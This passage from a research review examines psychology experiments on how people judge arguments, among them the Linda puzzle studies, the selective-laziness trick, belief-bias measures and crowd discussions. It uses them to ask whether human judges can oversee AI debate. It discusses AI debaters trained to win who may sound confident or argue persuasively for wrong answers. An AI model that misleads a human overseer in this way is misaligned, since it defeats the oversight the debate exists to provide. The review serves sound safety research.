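A second group of studies, by the psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and others, concerns informal fallacies. Textbooks list patterns of argument, such as the slippery slope and the appeal to authority, as mistakes. Hahn and Oaksford treat them as matters of degree. A slippery-slope argument is a good one if the first step really does make the last one likely. These studies measured whether people find such arguments more convincing when they have better grounds, often using probability theory as the standard. If *C* is a claim and *E* is the evidence offered for it, Bayes' rule says how far the evidence should move a person:

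$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}.$$

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a drug works. An independent expert would endorse it with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it doesn't. The endorsement is three times as likely if the drug works, so it should raise your confidence to 75%. An expert paid by the manufacturer might endorse the drug with probability 0.9 whether or not it works, in which case the endorsement should leave your confidence at 50%. People respond roughly this way. According to Mercier's 2016 review, they discount appeals to authority when the source is not an expert or has a conflict of interest.

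The same calculation applies to AI debate. A debater assigned an answer will argue for it whether or not it is right, so the fact that it does has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the content of its arguments can be informative. The studies of fallacies show that people can weigh content sensibly when they know the subject well enough to have some idea of the probabilities. They don't show whether people can do so when they have no idea of the probabilities and two skilled opponents suggest different ones.

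### Are untrained people good at this?

In another of the 2011 commentaries, *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments*, the philosopher Maralee Harrell argues that untrained people evaluate arguments poorly, and that several studies Mercier and Sperber cite show this. In one, people's judgment of who had the burden of proof depended on who spoke first. In another, people mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. Harrell also cites her own finding that untrained college students could identify an argument's conclusion but, without prompting, were bad at identifying its premises and how they supported the conclusion.

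Mercier and Sperber dispute her reading of these studies. They argue that the first speakers had opened with contentious claims, such as that abortion should not be illegal, so it was reasonable to expect them to defend their position. The repetitions were therefore not harmless, and participants were right to discount them. They add that people can argue well without being able to pick out premises or describe an argument's structure, just as they can speak a language fluently without being able to say what a verb is.

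The comparison with grammar is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little reason to trust debate judges. Another commentator, Christopher Wolfe, cites experiments by Anne Britt and colleagues in which 37% of college students failed to reject unsupported arguments, and 32% failed to reject unwarranted ones. Mercier and Sperber respond that most of the studies their critics cite are about more specialised skills, such as understanding long written arguments, rather than the basic ability to argue. They may be right, but a debate judge may have to read long written arguments.

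Wolfe also describes a study in which people agreed more with a claim when it came with an absurd reason than when it came with none. One absurd reason for walking to the store was that exercise "can lead to immortality". Mercier and Sperber point to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and others, which also found that poor reasons could be effective, but mostly stopped being so when the stakes rose. Like Petty and Cacioppo's result, this suggests that people evaluate reasons well only when they care about the conclusion. It is an open question whether someone who judges debates as a job would care enough.

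### Other accounts of what reasoning is for

Several commentators accepted that people use reasoning to argue but doubted that this is its main function. Jonathan Evans, a psychologist of reasoning, suggested that reasoning may have evolved for argument and later been used for individual thought as well. One of his examples is that politicians have held back from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the consequences. Jean-Louis Dessalles proposed that people argue to show off their ability to detect lies and errors. Mercier and Sperber replied that people who wanted to impress would look for the best possible argument, whereas most people use the first one that will do.

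In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran offer a rival view that draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. They suggest that reasoning is a conversation people have learned to hold with themselves, and that its purpose is to reach new conclusions. They also see a tension in the argumentative theory: if reasoning is for persuading others, discussion should make people quicker to defend what they already think, but people in groups often change their minds and find the truth. Mercier and Sperber reply that persuasion is only half of reasoning's function, and that the other half is evaluating arguments. They argue that listeners want accurate beliefs, and that speakers would have no reason to offer arguments to people who couldn't evaluate them. They add that a programmer designing a system to reason alone would have no obvious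 reason to make its reasoning a dialogue.

Santibáñez Yáñez (2012), in *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, asks how reasoning can serve the truth if speakers put little effort into their arguments and audiences usually accept merely decent ones. Mercier replies, in the 2012 article, that the benefit comes from the back and forth, in which people alternate between producing and evaluating arguments. He adds that when someone refuses a good argument, their reasoning may not be to blame, because people also want to seem consistent and may reject a challenge without reasoning about it. This could well be true, but it makes the claim about evaluation harder to test, since one can attribute any failure to something other than reasoning.

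In the same reply, Mercier concedes that the success of groups is not strong evidence for his theory over the classical view that reasoning exists to improve individual thought, because the classical view doesn't predict that groups should reason badly. The evidence that favours his theory is that individuals reason badly alone. This matters for AI debate because the findings that best support the theory have little to do with judges, and the encouraging findings about judges fit other theories as well.

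Mercier and Sperber developed the theory further in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*. *Why reason?* (2018), a review of the book, finds the evolutionary case well made apart from a few minor complaints. *The enduring enigma of reason* is more critical, questioning whether reason is a separate mental module, whether myside bias is an adaptation, and whether the benefits of reasoning to individuals, as opposed to groups, explain its evolution. Mascarenhas (2019) calls the theory an important advance, but objects that the book's sweeping criticism of earlier research is not entirely justified, because the psychology of reasoning has long covered much more than the giving of reasons. The case for trusting human debate judges could still hold if any of these objections were right, since they concern the origin and scope of reasoning more than how well people tell good arguments from bad.

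### Three conditions for good results

The theory predicts that reasoning works well under certain conditions. In his 2016 review, Mercier gives two main ones, dialogue and disagreement, and adds a third, shared incentives, which AI debaters lack. Dialogue exposes people to other people's arguments, and disagreement leads them to examine those arguments carefully, because people are most careful when they dislike the conclusion. When members of a group already agree, they tend to accept one another's arguments without much scrutiny and may end up with more extreme views than they started with.

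A debate between two AI systems provides dialogue and disagreement, but only between the debaters. Mercier's point about disagreement is about listeners who disagree with what they hear. A judge who starts out undecided has no stake in either conclusion, and so lacks the motive that makes listeners demanding. A judge who starts out favoring one side has that motive, but will be demanding mainly of the other side's arguments. If that judge started with the wrong answer, they will examine the honest debater's arguments more strictly. Mercier does think a strong argument can change people's minds even without dialogue, particularly if they held their original opinion weakly.

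### Does trust in judges depend on the evolutionary story?

The case for trusting human judges in AI debate does not have to depend on the evolutionary account. If experiments show that people accept sound arguments and reject unsound ones under the conditions of a debate, it does not matter why they evolved to do so. Someone could agree with Evans about the role of reasoning in individual thought, or with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later objected to the evolutionary account, and still rely on those experiments. People could also be poor judges of AI debates even if the evolutionary account is correct, because evolution only had to make listeners good enough for communication with other humans to be worthwhile on average.

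The evolutionary story would be most useful for predicting how people will judge in situations that nobody has tested, but there it is mostly a reason for caution. Sperber warns that cognitive systems may become "quite unreliable" in an environment unlike the one in which they evolved. Mercier and Sperber think most arguments are about local matters, such as who forgot to close the door or whether to take the bus. A debate over a long proof between two AI systems, each trained to win, is very different from these.

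The case for trusting judges therefore has to rest on measurements of how well people evaluate arguments, and in 2011 there were few. Mercier and Sperber explained that they had written more about producing arguments than about evaluating them because most existing research was about producing them. Direct tests of the asymmetry, in which the same people judged their own arguments and other people's, came later.

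## Experiments on judging other people's arguments, 2014 to 2026

From 2014, Mercier and several co-authors ran direct tests of how people judge arguments. They asked participants a question, showed them an argument against their answer, and recorded who changed their mind.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) wanted to rule out confidence as the reason correct answers spread through groups. They cite a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident member was right, all 24 pairs adopted that member's answer. When the more confident member was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. A debate judge who followed confidence in this way would be useless, because developers could train a model to sound sure of either answer.

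### One printed argument

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered the three questions in Frederick's test, including the bat-and-ball problem. After each question, they read a printed justification from an earlier participant. The researchers chose justifications of roughly equal length, without phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". The justification for answering 10 cents was that the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, which leaves 10 cents for the ball.

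The second experiment gave 215 people a logic puzzle online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is not, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

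Three follow-ups used the same characters. One showed every participant an argument for each answer. Another used arguments chosen at random from those earlier participants had written, in case the researchers had picked unusually persuasive ones.

| Experiment | Started wrong and changed to the right answer | Started right and changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frederick's three questions, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
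| Linda puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Linda puzzle, an argument for each answer | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Linda puzzle, randomly drawn opposing argument | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
| **Total** | **145 of 339 (43%)** | **0 of 79** |

The first row counts occasions rather than students, since each student answered three questions. In the second row, 62 of the 65 people who changed their minds could then explain the right answer.

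The remaining follow-up kept the arguments but changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The correct answer to this question is that nobody can tell, and the argument about Linda proves nothing. Only 1 of the 26 people who had started with the correct answer was persuaded by the argument. It had therefore persuaded people in the original puzzle because of its logic, not because it sounded clever.

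Everyone in the right-hand column had already found the right answer, and most could explain it. They could reject the opposing argument because they knew its conclusion was false, without finding the flaw in it, so the table doesn't show that people almost never fall for bad arguments. The people in the left-hand column are more like a debate judge, and 57% of them kept their wrong answer after reading a sound argument.

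The version with an argument on each side comes closest to a debate. Of the 55 people in the analysis, 5 were right before reading the arguments and 26 (47%) were afterwards. This is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but a judge who chose between two answers by tossing a coin would be right about as often. Debaters might do better than these printed arguments because they could answer each other.

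Confidence did not explain who changed their mind. Of the people who got the Linda puzzle wrong, 35% chose the top of the confidence scale, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about". The more confident half changed their minds slightly more often than the less confident half, 42% to 36%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough to convince some people at once, before they started looking for objections. If so, the result may not extend to arguments that take longer to follow.

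### Who persuades a group

In the third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. After exclusions, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer, including 4 in which the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers left out another group, which had a correct member but objected that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.

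The students then worked alone on two new puzzles. The answer to one was "yes" and to the other "cannot be determined", so nobody could solve both just by learning to say yes. Of the 55 students whose groups had given the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 had not understood the answer well enough to use it again.

The fourth experiment gave 151 French schoolchildren, aged about ten, three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. On the third, only 8 of 13 did. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10, because they count buying the stamp back at a higher price as a loss. In four groups, the children with the right answer were less confident on average than those who disagreed with them, and only one of these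 groups adopted the right answer.

The children who said €20 had done the sum correctly and could show their work, but Trouche and colleagues think they struggled to explain what was wrong with €10. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found something similar in 2015 with a version about a horse. People who had given the wrong answer did not change it when they saw the correct solution, unless the explanation dealt with the source of their mistake.

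Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, answer that their prediction was about group discussion, whereas this study involved only a participant and an experimenter. They add that the participants had already done the correct calculation and then added a mistaken step, so it is unsurprising that they needed help with that step. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it implies that a sound argument for the right answer is sometimes not enough unless someone also identifies the listener's mistake. An honest debater has good reason to do this, but may have to guess the mistake if the judge never speaks.

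Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, and they acknowledge that confidence may count for more on other problems. They also mention a 1999 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in which people read arguments for both answers to a range of problems. More people moved towards the answer that experts considered correct than away from it on most of the problems, but not on those about base rates, which experts had long disputed.

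### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

These experiments showed how people respond to other people's arguments, but did not compare this with how they treat their own. A fair comparison has to use the same argument for both. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) did this by tricking people into judging an argument they had written a few minutes earlier as if it were someone else's.

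The first experiment had 237 American participants, recruited online. They answered five short logic problems, each with five options, and gave a reason for each answer. In an invented example of this type of problem, a library has some novels, none of which anyone may borrow, and the reader must choose what follows about the library's books. The right answer is that some of them cannot be borrowed, but a hasty reader might say that none can be borrowed, or that nothing follows.

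Participants then saw all five problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and an argument for a different answer, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answers. On the fourth problem, the argument was really their own and the reminder was false. It gave the correct answer if they had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if they had been right.

When the researchers explained the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, along with three people who had switched to some other answer. Of the remaining 108, 56% had rejected their own argument, including 66% of those whose argument was invalid (42 of 64) and 41% of those whose argument was valid (18 of 44).

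The second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether a second look at the problem was enough to explain this. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer before they encountered the trick. This time 46% said they had noticed the trick. Of the 86 people left in the analysis, 58% rejected their own argument. They rejected 34 of the 49 invalid arguments (69%) and 16 of the 37 valid ones (43%).

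The share of people with the right answer fell from 53% to 43% when they reconsidered their answers while writing their arguments. It rose to 64% when they judged the same arguments presented as someone else's. But the design of the experiment produced some of this improvement, because the trick gave the right answer to everyone who had been wrong. If people had rejected 58% of the arguments at random, about 51% would have ended up with the right answer, so roughly 8 of the 21 points require no skill at judging arguments.

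The 56% and 58% rejection rates exclude the roughly half of participants who noticed the trick. People who had been right were more likely to notice it (64% against 41% in the first experiment, 61% against 30% in the second), so those who remained were worse than average at this problem. The exclusions may also have inflated the rejection rates, because someone who reads an argument closely and agrees with it is probably more likely to recognise it as their own than someone who dismisses it after a few words. In the extreme case, where everyone who noticed would otherwise have accepted their own argument, the true rejection rates would be 26% and 30%.

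That extreme is unlikely. Some of the excluded people may not have noticed anything, since only 32% of them in the first experiment, and 40% in the second, could say which problem the researchers had altered. But the finding that people reject more than half of their own arguments holds only for those who didn't notice the change, and nobody knows the figure for people in general. The finding that people reject more invalid arguments than valid ones is better supported, because even those who noticed the change did this on most of the unaltered problems.

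### Strictness or discrimination?

Being stricter with other people's arguments can look like being better at telling valid ones from invalid ones. For example, a hypothetical reader accepts 90% of her own valid arguments and 80% of her own invalid ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. She accepts 70% of other people's valid arguments and 53% of their invalid ones, a gap of 17 points. She seems to discriminate better when the arguments are other people's, but the wider gap comes only from her being stricter with them.

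Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Suppose each argument gives the reader an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and valid arguments make a better impression on average. The reader accepts every argument that makes a good enough impression. Her strictness is where she sets this threshold. Her discrimination is the distance between the average impressions that valid and invalid arguments make, measured in standard deviations and called d-prime:

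$$d' = z(\text{share of valid arguments accepted}) - z(\text{share of invalid arguments accepted}).$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The reader's *d′* is 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 for her own arguments and almost the same, 0.45, for other people's. The gap in percentage points grew only because her higher threshold is nearer the middle of the curve, where the same distance covers more arguments. If she had accepted 70% of valid arguments and 40% of invalid ones, *d′* would have been 0.78, a real improvement in discrimination.

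| | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reader, own arguments | 90% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Invented reader, others' arguments: stricter only | 70% | 53% | 0.45 |
| Invented reader, others' arguments: more discriminating | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Second 2016 experiment, own arguments | 76% | 80% | −0.13 |
| Second 2016 experiment, same problem, own argument presented as another's | 57% | 31% | 0.68 |
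| First 2016 experiment, own argument presented as another's | 59% | 34% | 0.63 |

The fourth row shows how often people kept their intuitive answer after writing an argument for it. They kept wrong answers about as often as right ones, so they showed no discrimination. When they judged their own arguments thinking they were someone else's, they were stricter and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The theory predicts this, but with 86 people the difference in *d′* is only about twice its standard error.

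At the second stage, the supposed author changed, and people who had been wrong also saw the right answer, presented as their own. This could account for some of the improvement, because it is easier to reject a wrong answer with the right one beside it. That weakens the experiment as evidence for the asymmetry, but it makes the second stage more like a debate, where the judge also sees two answers.

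A judge's strictness doesn't affect the choice between two debaters if it applies equally to both. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley used this principle to remove strictness from the measurement, by showing people two syllogisms and asking which was valid. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the probability of choosing correctly is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the reverse of *z* and converts a position on the curve back into a percentage. With a *d′* of 0.65, roughly the level in the 2016 experiments, a judge would pick the sound argument about 68% of the time. The arguments in the 2016 experiments were short and came from ordinary people who believed them, so this figure might be too high for a debate against a skilled opponent.

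### Trust in the source

Mercier and Sperber predict that people try harder to understand an argument from someone they respect, but that with the same effort they reach the same verdict whoever the speaker is. Sperber's example of a known liar who presents a clear proof is the extreme case.

Trouche, Shao and Mercier (2019), in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments*, ran four experiments on whether people's judgment of a proof depends on how much they trust its source or how confident they are in the answer it challenges. Confidence had no effect, but trust sometimes did. The researchers conclude from response times and people's success on later problems that trust affected how many times people considered an argument but had no direct effect on how they judged it. Mercier and Sperber summarize this work more favorably, writing that trust "did not seem to affect participants'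 evaluation of the arguments".

The distinction between effort and judgment matters less for a debate than for the theory. If a judge reads a distrusted debater's proof once instead of twice and misses the point, the verdict is just as wrong as if the judge had been biased. Requiring judges to reread both sides could reduce this problem. It should also be smaller when the debaters are two copies of the same model, since the judge has no initial reason to trust one more than the other.

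### Prior beliefs

Outside logic puzzles, there is much more evidence that what people already believe affects how they judge an argument. In the best-known experiment, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper selected 48 Stanford students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that capital punishment deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't, along with criticisms of their methods. The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence 3.2 points higher than the other, while opponents rated it 2.2 points lower. After reading both, each group reported that its original view had become stronger.

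Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got very similar ratings, with differences of 4.1 and 2.2 points. But they doubt that the evidence drove the two groups apart. The original study had no control condition, and it measured change by asking the students to report it themselves. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved toward the side favored by the evidence they read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had also found that people rarely become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

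This is more encouraging for democracy than for debate, where the judge must pick a side. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of the wrong answer and hears evidence that is three times as likely if the right answer is true. A judge who updates perfectly will still be 75% sure of the wrong answer, and one who discounts the evidence because it is unwelcome will be even more sure of it.

More recent experiments compare the influence of belief with that of argument quality. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, for example that abortion should be legal. The participants then rated the quality of one argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Good arguments offered relevant evidence, appeals to authority relied on a public figure's endorsement,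 and inconsistent arguments included a point against their own conclusion.

People rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. Ratings of the same argument differed by about 1.95 points between someone who completely rejected its claim and someone who completely accepted it. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports on three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, published in *Cognition*. In these experiments, belief in the claim had about three times the effect of argument quality. One experiment included inconsistent arguments that used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions, and left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

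These comparisons somewhat overstate the usual effect of belief because they compare people at opposite ends of the belief scale. In the 2024 study, two people who leaned only slightly in opposite directions would differ by about 0.65 points, less than the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority.

These results are harder to reconcile with Mercier's claim that people evaluate arguments most carefully when they disagree with the conclusion, which implies that disagreement should help them tell good arguments from bad. In the 2024 study, people who disagreed with a conclusion gave lower ratings to good and bad arguments alike, and the gap between the two stayed about the same. Wolfe and Kurby found the same pattern using signal detection theory in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. In their first experiment, people were more willing to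 reject arguments whose claims they disbelieved, but were no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. If this pattern holds in a debate, judges would be stricter only toward the side they disagree with, whereas equal strictness toward both sides would cancel out.

*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) found some support for the idea that people judge arguments by how well they fit with their other beliefs, and no evidence that uniquely supported motivated reasoning as an explanation for the bias. If people do judge arguments by this fit, a judge with no stake in the outcome could be just as biased as one with a stake.

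### Does the bias come after a fair evaluation?

In his 2016 review, Mercier replied to this kind of evidence by suggesting that people first evaluate an argument fairly and then think of counterarguments, which nobody is there to answer. He supported this by pointing out that people judge arguments well in other settings and change their minds much more often when they can discuss their objections. For example, written messages in favour of flu vaccination had little effect, while discussions with experts increased support for it.

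The comparison with discussion is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people judged the written messages fairly, because experts in a discussion can also answer questions and win people's trust. The reply also fits the experiments on changing minds better than those of Deans-Browne and colleagues, who asked people how good an argument was, not whether it persuaded them. To explain their results, Mercier would have to say that people's counterarguments lowered their opinion of the argument itself. This is possible, and Mercier lists as an open question whether prior belief or trust biases people's initial evaluation of an argument.

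A debate judge gives a verdict at the end, so the timing of the bias would not change it. But if Mercier is right that the bias arises after the first reading, a practical remedy is to let judges state their objections so that the debaters can answer them. This may do less good if the bias is there from the first reading. For most real questions, the 2019 experiments can't settle when the bias arises, because they used only arguments that prove their conclusions. Trouche, Shao and Mercier hypothesize that people might judge other arguments just as objectively.

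## Discussion on questions without a demonstrable answer, 1985 to 2026

On Wason's selection task, a correct answer usually spreads through a group of five once one member has it. Most questions that people argue about have answers that are harder to prove. Researchers have since studied larger groups and questions ranging from logic puzzles to whether a stranger is lying. Discussion still tends to help, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the answer becomes harder to demonstrate, and under some conditions discussion does harm.

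### A puzzle in a crowded room

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, asked how ideas that seem wrong at first, such as the earth going round the sun, become widely accepted. They gave 226 first-year students in Lyon the bat-and-ball problem and the puzzle about whether Linda is married. The students sat in 12 groups of 11 to 25 and worked alone for five minutes, writing down an answer every minute. Students in six of the groups then discussed the puzzle with their neighbours, while those in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

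The right answer spread quickly when students could talk, even if only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 had started with it. When they could only look at each other's answers, it did not spread at all on the Linda puzzle, and on the bat-and-ball problem the number of right answers grew no faster than when students worked alone. In one of the talking groups, nobody had the right answer after the first five minutes or at the end. Each of these puzzles requires a single insight, so the group probably had no partial solutions to combine, whereas people can combine them on the selection task.

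Online follow-up experiments tested other reasons people might change their minds. Telling people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer to the Linda puzzle persuaded nobody. When the experimenters said which answer was right, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it. When they added an argument, 78% did. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer without being given an argument, only 7 could give a complete argument for it afterwards.

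A debate judge usually reads arguments without being able to question anyone, so experiments with written arguments resemble the judge's position more closely than the classroom does. In one experiment, people who had changed their minds about the Linda problem wrote arguments for the next group of participants to read, and this was repeated for eight generations. The arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning, because people reconstructed them in their own words instead of reciting them. But the researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments. The result therefore shows that people who understand an argument can convince others with it, but it is little evidence of how far the correct answer would spread without that selection.

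Claidière and colleagues used a simple model to work that out. Suppose 10% of people find the answer on their own, and everyone else reads one argument from somebody in the previous generation. Let *t* be the probability that a person who reads a correct argument accepts it and can repeat it. The share of people with the correct argument, *p*, then settles where

$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,t\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{0.1}{1-0.9\,t}.$$

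If *t* is 0.9, the share settles at 53%. In one of their experiments *t* was about 0.33, which gives 14%. Even if every reader saw a correct argument, the share could not rise above 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.33, or 40%. People do far better than this in conversation, presumably because they can say which step they don't follow.

Both puzzles are short, and everyone in these experiments already had the arithmetic or logic they needed. Claidière and colleagues did not test answers that take many steps or depend on background knowledge. In their closest experiment, some people read an incomplete argument, such as a bare statement that Linda's marital status makes no difference. It persuaded 22% of those who had been wrong, compared with 50% for a complete argument. Of the 26 people it persuaded, 18 could write out the whole argument, so they must have filled in the missing part themselves. Listeners can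 do this when the missing part is easy, but very few could if it required a year of organic chemistry.

Claidière and colleagues reply that difficult ideas do spread through argument, and give the example of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Mathematicians accepted it promptly even though it contradicted beliefs on which some of the most eminent among them had staked their careers. This is a good example of people accepting an unwelcome proof, but as mathematicians they could check it.

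### Estimates, and the trouble with averages

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, repeated the classroom experiment at science festivals in 11 French towns, with 1,958 visitors in 33 groups of roughly 20 to 200. People thought alone for five minutes and then talked with their neighbours for ten. On the Linda puzzle, the share of right answers rose from 12% to 84%. On a version of the bat-and-ball problem about a candy and a baguette, it rose from 41% to 91%. Before the discussion, the right answer had a majority in 2 of the 13 groups that worked on these puzzles, and afterwards it had one in all 13. (Mercier and Claidière write that every talking group in the 2017 experiment also ended with a correct majority, but this can't be true of the group in which nobody found the answer.)

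Other groups estimated how many goals players scored in the 2010 football World Cup (145) or how many elevators the Empire State Building has (73). People can't prove such an answer to each other without looking it up, but they can offer reasons, such as the number of matches in a World Cup. The average person's error fell from 96 goals to 52 on the World Cup question, but only from 55 elevators to 48 on the other.

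Individual errors can shrink without anyone learning anything about the answer. Suppose three people guess 100, 140 and 240 goals, and the correct number is 145. Their errors are 45, 5 and 95, or 48 on average, while the average of their guesses is 160, which is only 15 off. If they talk and settle on 150, 160 and 170, the average individual error falls to 15, but the average guess is still 160. They have only moved towards the middle, and averaging their original guesses would have reduced the error just as much without any discussion.

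Something like this seems to have happened with the World Cup question. The guesses bunched together, but the groups' average guesses got no closer to the truth overall. Two of the four groups' averages improved and two got worse. On the elevator question, all six groups' averages improved, because nearly everyone had guessed too low and the discussion moved them upwards. That smaller gain is better evidence that people learned from each other.

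Mercier and Claidière argue that people responded to arguments on both questions, because they moved much more towards the right answer than towards their group's initial average. However, a few very high guesses can raise an average well above what most people guessed, so people drifting towards the typical guess could also have produced this pattern.

Joaquin Navajas and others had found in 2018 that very short discussions improve estimates. Members of a crowd of 5,180 individually answered questions of this kind, then discussed them in groups of five for about a minute each. According to Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, the average of four groups' answers was closer to the truth than the average of 1,400 individual answers. Averaging alone can't explain this, since four groups contain only 20 people. The members might have exchanged useful information or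 reasons, or given more weight to those who knew more about the question.

Mercier and Claidière also tried two ethical questions, one about how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work. About a quarter of the answers fitted none of their categories, there was no right answer to score against, and they drew no firm conclusions.

### Lies and false news

In his 2016 review, Mercier gives five examples of tasks on which discussion helps even though the answer is harder to demonstrate: detecting lies, forecasting political and economic events, solving biology problems, making medical diagnoses and deciding court cases. He charts how much better groups did than individuals. The chart's scale goes up to three times the individual score for logic puzzles and 1.3 times for these five tasks.

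Such ratios exaggerate the contrast. Someone who guesses whether a speaker is lying will be right half the time, so even a perfect group could only double that score. On a puzzle that 10% of people solve, a group could do ten times better than individuals. The share of errors that discussion removes is a fairer measure, but the gains are also small by that measure.

Mercier's example for lie detection is a set of four experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, in which people watched videos of speakers who were lying or telling the truth. According to Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport*, groups of three spotted up to 62% of lies, while the best average for individuals was 54%. Business Standard (2015) gives the overall accuracy in one of the experiments as 53.2% for groups and 48.7% for individuals. A majority vote can't account for that difference, because if three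 people are each right 48.7% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right 48% of the time. So the discussion probably helped, but it only raised accuracy from just below chance to just above it.

The advantage may not be reliable either. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues note in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* that Klein and Epley's groups were no better than individuals at recognising true statements, and cite two other studies that found no advantage for groups at all. In their own experiment, 250 people judged whether written accounts of holidays were true. Most then read other people's verdicts and reasons, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. Some of the gain may have come from a second look, since the comparison with people who read only a summary of the account just missed statistical significance.

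This experiment resembles a debate more closely than most experiments do, because the participants read reasons and then decided alone. The verdicts they read were right about 70% of the time. The participants would have done slightly better by ignoring the reasons and copying one of these verdicts at random. On this task, people seem to have gained less from the reasons than they could have from the verdicts alone, which is the opposite of what happened on the Linda puzzle.

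Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, report a more encouraging result. They asked 111 students to rate two true and two false news stories, one of which claimed that mammograms raise the risk of thyroid cancer. The students then considered two of the stories alone, in writing, and discussed the other two for six minutes in groups of three. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 means a confident correct answer, ratings of the false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion and from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone. The second increase could be due to chance.

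A student who became more suspicious of everything would also do better on false stories, but worse on true ones. Accuracy on the true stories fell from 3.30 to 3.15, though this change could be chance. Averaged over true and false stories, accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant either. The experiment clearly shows that students became stricter, but not that they became better at telling true stories from false ones. The average includes stories that students considered alone, so discussion may have improved this ability more than the average suggests.

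### Diagnosis and background knowledge

A medical diagnosis may be demonstrable to experienced doctors but a matter of opinion to everyone else. *Comparing the Efficacy of Individual Approaches and Team-Based Approaches* gave ten clinical cases to 100 first-year medical students, 25 of whom worked alone and 75 in teams of three. The teams scored 7.52 and the individuals 7.44. Three of the cases were too easy to show a difference, since every individual got full marks on them. But on the hardest case, the teams scored lower than the individuals (−0.44 against −0.08, with marks deducted for wrong answers). With only 25 teams, that could be chance, but there is no sign that students who knew the answer persuaded their teammates.

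Other studies do find a benefit. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of 15 studies, includes one in which pairs of novices made more accurate diagnoses than novices working alone. Mercier's comments on education suggest a reason for the mixed results. He writes that students can sometimes solve a problem together that none of them could solve alone, but only if someone has already taught them the concepts it requires. Discussion mostly spreads and combines what they already know. This is close to Laughlin and Ellis's condition that the members who are wrong must know enough to recognize the correct answer when someone proposes it.

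### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also choose the wrong answer when every member would recognise the right one. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a kind of experiment now known as a hidden profile. Researchers divide the information among the members so that the group as a whole has enough to identify the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one, which groups often choose.

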